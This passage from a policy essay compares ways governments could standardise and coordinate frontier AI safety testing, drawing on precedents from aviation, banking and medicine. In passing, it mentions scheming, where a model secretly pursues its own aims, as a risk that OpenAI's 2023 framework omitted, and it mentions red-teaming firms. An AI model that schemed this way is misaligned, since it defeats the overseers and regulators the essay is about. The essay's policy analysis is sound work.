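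Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties for advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product law, built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how it applies to models before then.

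Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. She notes that OpenAI itself says a model reserved for internal research played the largest confirmed role in its incident. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even inside the company. On that reading, whether the exemption covered OpenAI's model depends largely on whether the company was already using it for its own work or only testing it.

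The Commission may be able to act without settling this question. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping their promises under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If California had copied the AI Act's exemption, both jurisdictions might now have the same gap. Because the laws differ, the EU can compare its own law with California's.

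### The case for standardizing now

Without common terms, it is hard to tell which developers test well. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that companies define dangerous capabilities differently and often loosely. For example, OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and careful readers could disagree about whether a model had reached that level.

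Pistillo wants standards bodies to divide each dangerous capability into the smaller skills it depends on. For a long cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw, exploiting it and following a plan over many steps. Companies would then report on the same skills, and outsiders could see which ones a company had not tested. He suggests developers start with an agreement among themselves, which bodies such as ISO could turn into a formal standard and update regularly.

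Common reporting would also expose weak testing. If every report stated the number of attempts, the tools and the computation allowed, readers could see when one laboratory had tried a task once and another ten times. The first joint exercise shows how useful such detail is, since the institutes found the differences in their software only after sharing code and transcripts.

A shared test is also possible, at least for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and grades systems on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons keeps some prompts hidden so developers can't simply train their models on them.

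The first version used only English and judged one reply at a time, so it couldn't detect dangers that emerge over a long conversation. It also wasn't designed for agents that act on their own. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. A law that required a high grade would turn a useful comparison into an approval, even for uses the test didn't cover.

### The case for waiting

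*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is useful. When a law states only a general goal, developers, auditors and officials have to work out what it means in practice. Standards bodies and national authorities can collect what they learn and pass it to the Commission, which can then adjust the rules. Fixing the details too early would cut this process short.

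Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still want legal certainty in the long run, and accept uncertainty only within reasonable limits. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't show that leaving terms open has led to safer AI. Uncertainty can also weaken audits, since an auditor who doesn't know what the law requires may approve almost anything.

A more concrete reason to wait is that tests become outdated quickly. The institutes acknowledged that the maths test in their first exercise was probably already too easy to distinguish between strong models. Company policies have become outdated quickly too. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's framework of December 2023 did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, although outside testers were examining OpenAI's models for it a year later. A common standard based on that framework would have omitted scheming everywhere the standard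 applied.

Waiting to set a common standard is informative only if regulators can compare the test results gathered in the meantime. If each laboratory keeps its methods private and uses its own terms, regulators may learn little from another two years of testing. This favours agreeing early on how to describe tests, even if it is too soon to agree on which tests to require.

### What could be common first

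Some parts of a standard would do less damage than others if they turned out to be wrong.

| Common element | Likely harm if it is wrong | How governments could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and units | Misleading comparisons | Revise definitions, at the cost of breaking the link with older reports |
| Incident reports | Officials miss accidents that the form leaves out | Add a category |
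| Disclosure of test conditions | Wasted work, or missing details | Add or remove questions |
| Fixed test sets | Every country misses the same danger, and developers train for the test | Replace the tests, after which old scores no longer compare |
| Pass marks | Every country approves the same dangerous model | Raise the mark, over objections from companies that already passed |

A common pass mark commits every government to the same decision, whereas disclosure lets each reach its own conclusion from the same facts. The joint exercises show that a score can shift by several points for reasons unrelated to the model. They also did not compare scores with real-world harm, so they can't show which score would be safe enough.

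The evidence for this ranking is thin. The exercises involved only a few models, most of them openly released and none recent. No group of countries has yet required frontier models to reach a common pass mark, so the prediction that a bad pass mark would last is based on theory and experience in other industries.

A shared vocabulary may also carry risks. Bronk and Jacoby warn that shared categories limit what regulators notice, and incident reports depend on such categories. California's law, for example, counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would not qualify under that heading, although it might be the best available warning. If every country adopted the same definition, none would require such a break-in to be reported as a loss of control.

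A crude pass mark might also do more good than the ranking implies. The Basel Accord's capital minimum was a rough number too, yet banks now hold more capital than they did before it. A rough minimum for AI could be worthwhile if it made developers test models they would otherwise have released unchecked.

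## Arrangements that combine common rules with local variation

Several arrangements make part of a rule common and leave the rest to each jurisdiction. They differ mainly in who can correct a mistake. A crude common test does less lasting harm if some government is free to improve on it.

Suppose that ten countries require developers to test whether a frontier model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test consists of written questions. Officials in country A discover that a model which passed can still guide an amateur if it has software for planning laboratory work, which the test doesn't allow. The developer has its headquarters in country B and sells access to the model in all ten countries from its own servers. Someone now has to require a better test, the other nine governments have to hear about the problem, and the developer may look for a way to keep selling the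 model unchanged. (If the developer had published the weights, no arrangement could recall the copies, and a better test would protect people only from later models.)

### A minimum that countries may exceed

Civil aviation already has minimum standards, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how governments build on them. Many countries ask more of foreign aircraft than ICAO does. China accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's. The US regulator, the FAA, checks whether other governments meet the standards and can bar a country's airlines if its government does not. Countries can also act alone in an emergency, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an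 airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

If the treaty set only minimum tests for AI models, country A would not need anyone's approval to add a test that lets the model use tools. If the model failed, the developer would have to fix it or withdraw it from A. A fix would probably reach customers everywhere, since the developer runs one model for all of them. But if A is a small market, the developer might leave and keep selling the old model in the other nine countries. Their governments would learn of the fault only if A told them, so the treaty should require A to report it.

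A common minimum standard limits arbitrage to the gap between the minimum and stricter rules, and it stops governments from weakening their rules below the minimum. It only partly protects against lock-in, because a country can add what the common test left out but can't drop a requirement that turns out to be harmful, such as a test that makes laboratories write down a working recipe for a weapon.

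Critics worry that a minimum standard will become a maximum. Legislation can cause this, as some pending US bills would, and so can technical agreements. Trager and colleagues mention the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose certification schemes forbid countries to repeat one another's tests, so that no government can make the process more onerous or political. A treaty can avoid this by stating that countries may set stricter rules, as the Basel Accord did, but this has little effect if governments don't use that freedom. Spain's bank regulator set stricter rules before the 2008 crisis, but few others did.

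### Mutual recognition with a way out

Mutual recognition helps trade more than a floor does, but it makes it harder for country A to act on its discovery. If the ten countries accept each other's approvals, A has to admit the model because B has approved it, even though A's officials know about the fault.

If approval in one country counts everywhere, a developer that fails one country's test can apply in another. Suppose ten countries test a dangerous system, and each test independently has a 0.2 probability of missing the danger. The probability that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, so a developer willing to keep applying would usually get approval.

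An emergency clause would help by letting country A suspend its recognition of the model while B investigated, much as regulators who had accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX later grounded it. B might suspect A of protecting its own AI companies, so the clause should give A a deadline for showing its evidence. Alternatively, the countries could recognise each other's test results but decide for themselves whether to approve the model. A would then accept B's record of the written test and run only the missing part.

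*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) suggests making such gaps easier to find with "crosswalks", which match the requirements in one framework to those in another. A crosswalk between A's new rule and B's old one would show that only A tests models with tools. However, it wouldn't oblige B to change its test, and officials would have to update the crosswalk whenever either country changed its rule. The paper also recommends that governments refer to international standards in their own laws while adding national requirements, and it points to sandboxes shared by Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as places to try such methods across borders.

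### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a floor with an inspector and a penalty. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, much as ICAO audits governments. The scheme has five steps, the last of them optional:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, leaving military systems aside.
2. Each country regulates its own industry. It might license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
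3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.
5. A country keeps its certificate only if its own law includes these trade restrictions.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a country that breaks the rules burdens whoever does it, so each government would rather leave it to others. Under this step, a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that this version needs more political will to launch, and that one large market's departure could lead others to leave.

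In the two-jurisdiction game, the trade restrictions would reduce the business a lax country could attract. The developer in the example would gain little by moving to an uncertified country, because it could lose all ten markets and perhaps its supply of chips.

Correcting the faulty test could still be slow. Country A could add its own test at once, but the other nine countries would stay certified under the old one until the organisation changed the standard and each country changed its law. The scheme would work better if auditors checked results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already judges countries on 11 outcomes. An AI auditor could give a national laboratory a model with a known dangerous capability and see whether the laboratory found it. Such a check might have exposed the faulty test before Country A did.

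*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common ways certification fails. Certificate holders may not do what the certificate stands for, or they may do it without achieving the programme's goal. Country A has found a failure of the second kind, since ten governments are conscientiously administering a test that doesn't work.

The first kind is likely where governments lack inspectors. Trager and colleagues reply that the organisation could inspect companies for any government that asked, while that government remained responsible for punishing them. They cite ICAO, which arranged for specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people in Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. But countries with leading developers would fear that foreign inspectors might take trade secrets home, so the proposal lets those countries do their own inspections.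 The organisation would therefore see the least of the companies that build the most capable models.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. They cite research finding that trade-linked treaties were more likely to achieve their aims, but few of those treaties had to deal with products that anyone can copy. The great powers' interests also diverge more over AI than over aviation, so the scheme might have to begin with a small group of countries.

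### Licensed private regulators

International standards can leave the most difficult decisions to companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards Faveri and colleagues want laws to refer to, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets it decide how to measure them. Hadfield and Clark also doubt that governments will agree on the details, citing an effort to harmonize medical device rules that began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, a company their proposal would cover.

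Under one proposal, each government would set the outcome it wants and license several private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

For biological weapons, the government would first set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find dangerous behaviour. An expert group would decide whether the testing of each company applying for a licence "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help non-state groups produce certain toxins. The group would reassess the companies as methods improved, so legislators would not have to write the test.

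Suppose the developer in the example has hired a private regulator, Q, which tests models only with written questions, while a rival, P, also lets models use tools. Country A suspends Q's licence, so the developer has to hire P or leave A. Switching to P could be faster than waiting for a new official test to be written, since P's method already exists. P would also have a commercial reason to tell the other nine governments what Q had missed. But the developer could still use Q in any country where Q remained licensed.

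Hadfield and Clark see advantages in each country licensing private regulators separately. In their example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness using three different methods. One country licenses all seven, another licenses six, and a third licenses four. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all three, even though the countries have not agreed on a common rule.

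Private regulators might go easy on the companies that pay them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's oversight of Boeing as warnings. They reply that their scheme would add government supervision, that supervising five or ten regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies, and that competitors could expose one another's cheating. But few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator might depend heavily on each one. If six developers shared three private regulators, each regulator would have two customers on average and could lose half its income by rejecting a model. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI.

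Outcomes can also be hard to measure. Officials can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but biological attacks are too rare for this kind of comparison. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark suggest that poorer countries could rely on richer ones' oversight. That would save money, but a mistaken licensing decision in one country would then spread to others.

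### Departures that other regulators approve

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes a common rule for bank regulation that a country could ask to replace. Regulators from other countries would review the request, monitor any departure they approved, and disallow it if it increased risk to the global financial system. For example, Romano suggests that a country might replace Basel's risk weights with a simple leverage ratio and a rule that requires banks to issue subordinated debt, whose holders are among the first creditors to lose money if a bank fails.

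Unlike a floor, this procedure lets a country remove a harmful requirement. The reviewers also have to read the country's evidence, so they can learn from it. In the example, country A would ask to replace the written test, and experts from the other nine would see why. But A's people would remain exposed while the reviewers deliberated. For AI, it would be safer to let a country tighten its test immediately and ask for review afterwards, and to require advance approval only for weakening it. The developer could still sell the unchanged model in the other nine countries until they changed their own tests.

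Critics fear that letting countries depart from common rules would start a race to the bottom. A contribution published by Eurofi (2024), a European forum on financial regulation, warned that this could happen if countries applied the latest Basel rules too differently. But countries also depart from common rules without approval. Davies (2025) observed that the United States was moving away from Basel III even though its representatives had backed a statement calling for the rules to be implemented "in full and consistently". A review procedure might at least require a government to explain such a departure, though it could not make a powerful government comply.

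A more serious problem is that reviewers have to decide whether a departure raises systemic risk, which Romano herself says nobody has a settled way to measure. She cites a survey that found ten definitions and 31 measures of it. AI regulators would have similar trouble estimating the risk of a catastrophe. They could more easily run the old and new tests on the same models and compare which dangerous capabilities each test found.

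Financial supervisors already review each other's work. In *Peer review in networked financial supervision*, Galán and Svetiev trace two decades of such reviews in the EU. Reviewers moved from checking whether countries had applied common rules towards asking how well supervision worked and why countries differed. *Transnational peer review for regulating financial stability* found scope for productive dialogue in three Australian cases. The EU and Australian experience suggests that regulators can learn from peer review, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers would refuse a request from a powerful country.

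Romano's 2019 account of the procedure sets no end date for an approved departure, although she wants global standards updated periodically. She has argued separately for "sunset" provisions, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains her reasoning that legislators in a crisis often act before they understand its causes and need a second chance. Reviewers could combine the two ideas by approving a departure for three years, after which the country would have to show what it had learned.

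### Networks that share findings without sharing rules

National AI institutes can warn one another without a treaty on how each government must respond. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer such networks to a central body, which they consider premature. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If several institutes work on the same problem, one can succeed where another fails, and their differences provide natural experiments.

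In the example, A's institute could send its findings to the other nine institutes within days, and they could repeat the test on the same model. None of the other arrangements would necessarily be faster. The institutes could also ask the developer to fix the model, which would protect customers in all ten countries. But the developer could refuse, and each government would then have to rely on its own law.

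A's institute might also withhold the details because a full description of how the model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, or because the developer gave the institute access on condition of secrecy. A network therefore needs to set up secure channels and agreements with developers before anyone finds a fault. Warnings don't reach every regulator automatically, as the EU found after OpenAI's hacking incident.

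The main objection to networks is that they don't address regulatory arbitrage or the weakening of rules. Kerry and colleagues would answer that waiting for a central authority is worse when AI changes quickly and governments disagree. That is a good reason to build a network now, but not to rely on it alone. They also note that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the internet later. Adding protections later is a poor model for a technology whose early failures could be catastrophic.

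### Trials before a rule and expiry dates after it

A central government can also delay a common rule until it has tried several versions. Romano describes a trial that the US Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004. The agency had long restricted short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. It lifted the restriction for some companies chosen at random, found that the harm their managers had predicted did not occur, and in 2007 voted to end the restriction. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it adopted a narrower restriction. A trial in calm markets is weak evidence about what will happen in a panic, and a trial of AI rules in ordinary years would have the same limitation.

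Random assignment would also work badly for frontier models, because developers release too few of them. Officials could instead give each model every proposed test. If the ten countries had spent a year doing this before choosing a common test, they might have discovered that written questions missed the dangerous capability. Such a trial would leave the countries without a common rule for a year, and a developer could use that time to release a model in whichever country checked least. Requiring every country to run at least one of the tests would reduce that risk.

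An expiry date limits how long a rule can last after officials discover a fault in it, but doesn't make them correct the fault sooner. If the common test expires every four years and A is equally likely to find the fault at any time, the average wait between discovery and expiry is two years. Until the test expires, the developer can keep using it in any country that has no power to add its own. The rule therefore also needs an emergency procedure.

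Expiry can also remove a good rule. If renewal needs every country's consent, a single refusal ends a rule that all the others support. If a simple majority is enough, renewal becomes almost certain and the review may become a formality. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee change. For example, Congress made its temporary ban on internet access taxes permanent.

Under EU law, a medicine's authorisation must be renewed once, after five years, so that regulators can check whether its benefits still outweigh its risks. According to Pink Sheet's *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals*, a 2022 report called the renewal "inefficient", and the European Commission proposed abolishing it. A scheduled review may add little when regulators already collect safety reports continuously. AI regulators don't yet have a steady supply of such reports, so the case for scheduled reviews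 is stronger for AI.

Countries can avoid losing protection by letting the test expire while keeping the duty to test. If the ten countries failed to agree on a new method by the deadline, each would have to choose its own. Developers would therefore want governments to agree, because otherwise they might face ten different tests.

### What governments have tried

Most of these arrangements have precedents in other industries, but few exist for frontier models.

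| Arrangement | Closest use so far | Position for frontier models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum floor | Aviation standards and bank capital | No worldwide floor for testing before release |
| Mutual recognition | Chemical safety data, and goods sold between Australia and New Zealand | No such agreement among the United States, China and the EU |
| Certification of countries | Audits of governments in aviation, shipping and money laundering | Proposal only |
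| Regulatory markets | Private rating agencies and delegated inspectors, without the full system of licensing by outcome | Illinois has required private audits; licensed assessors appear only in bills |
| Reviewed departures | Peer review among financial supervisors | Proposal only |
| Institute networks | The network of AI institutes founded in 2024 | Joint testing, with no common power over developers |
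| Trials first or expiry dates | The US short-selling trial and renewals of EU medicines | Proposed expiry dates in some US bills |

The institute network has the longest record with AI models, but it has mainly compared testing methods. It has not yet shown how ten governments would respond to an urgent warning. A drill could test this. One institute would receive a model with a hidden but harmless capability that the standard test misses, and officials would record how long each of the other governments took to learn of it and order a fix.
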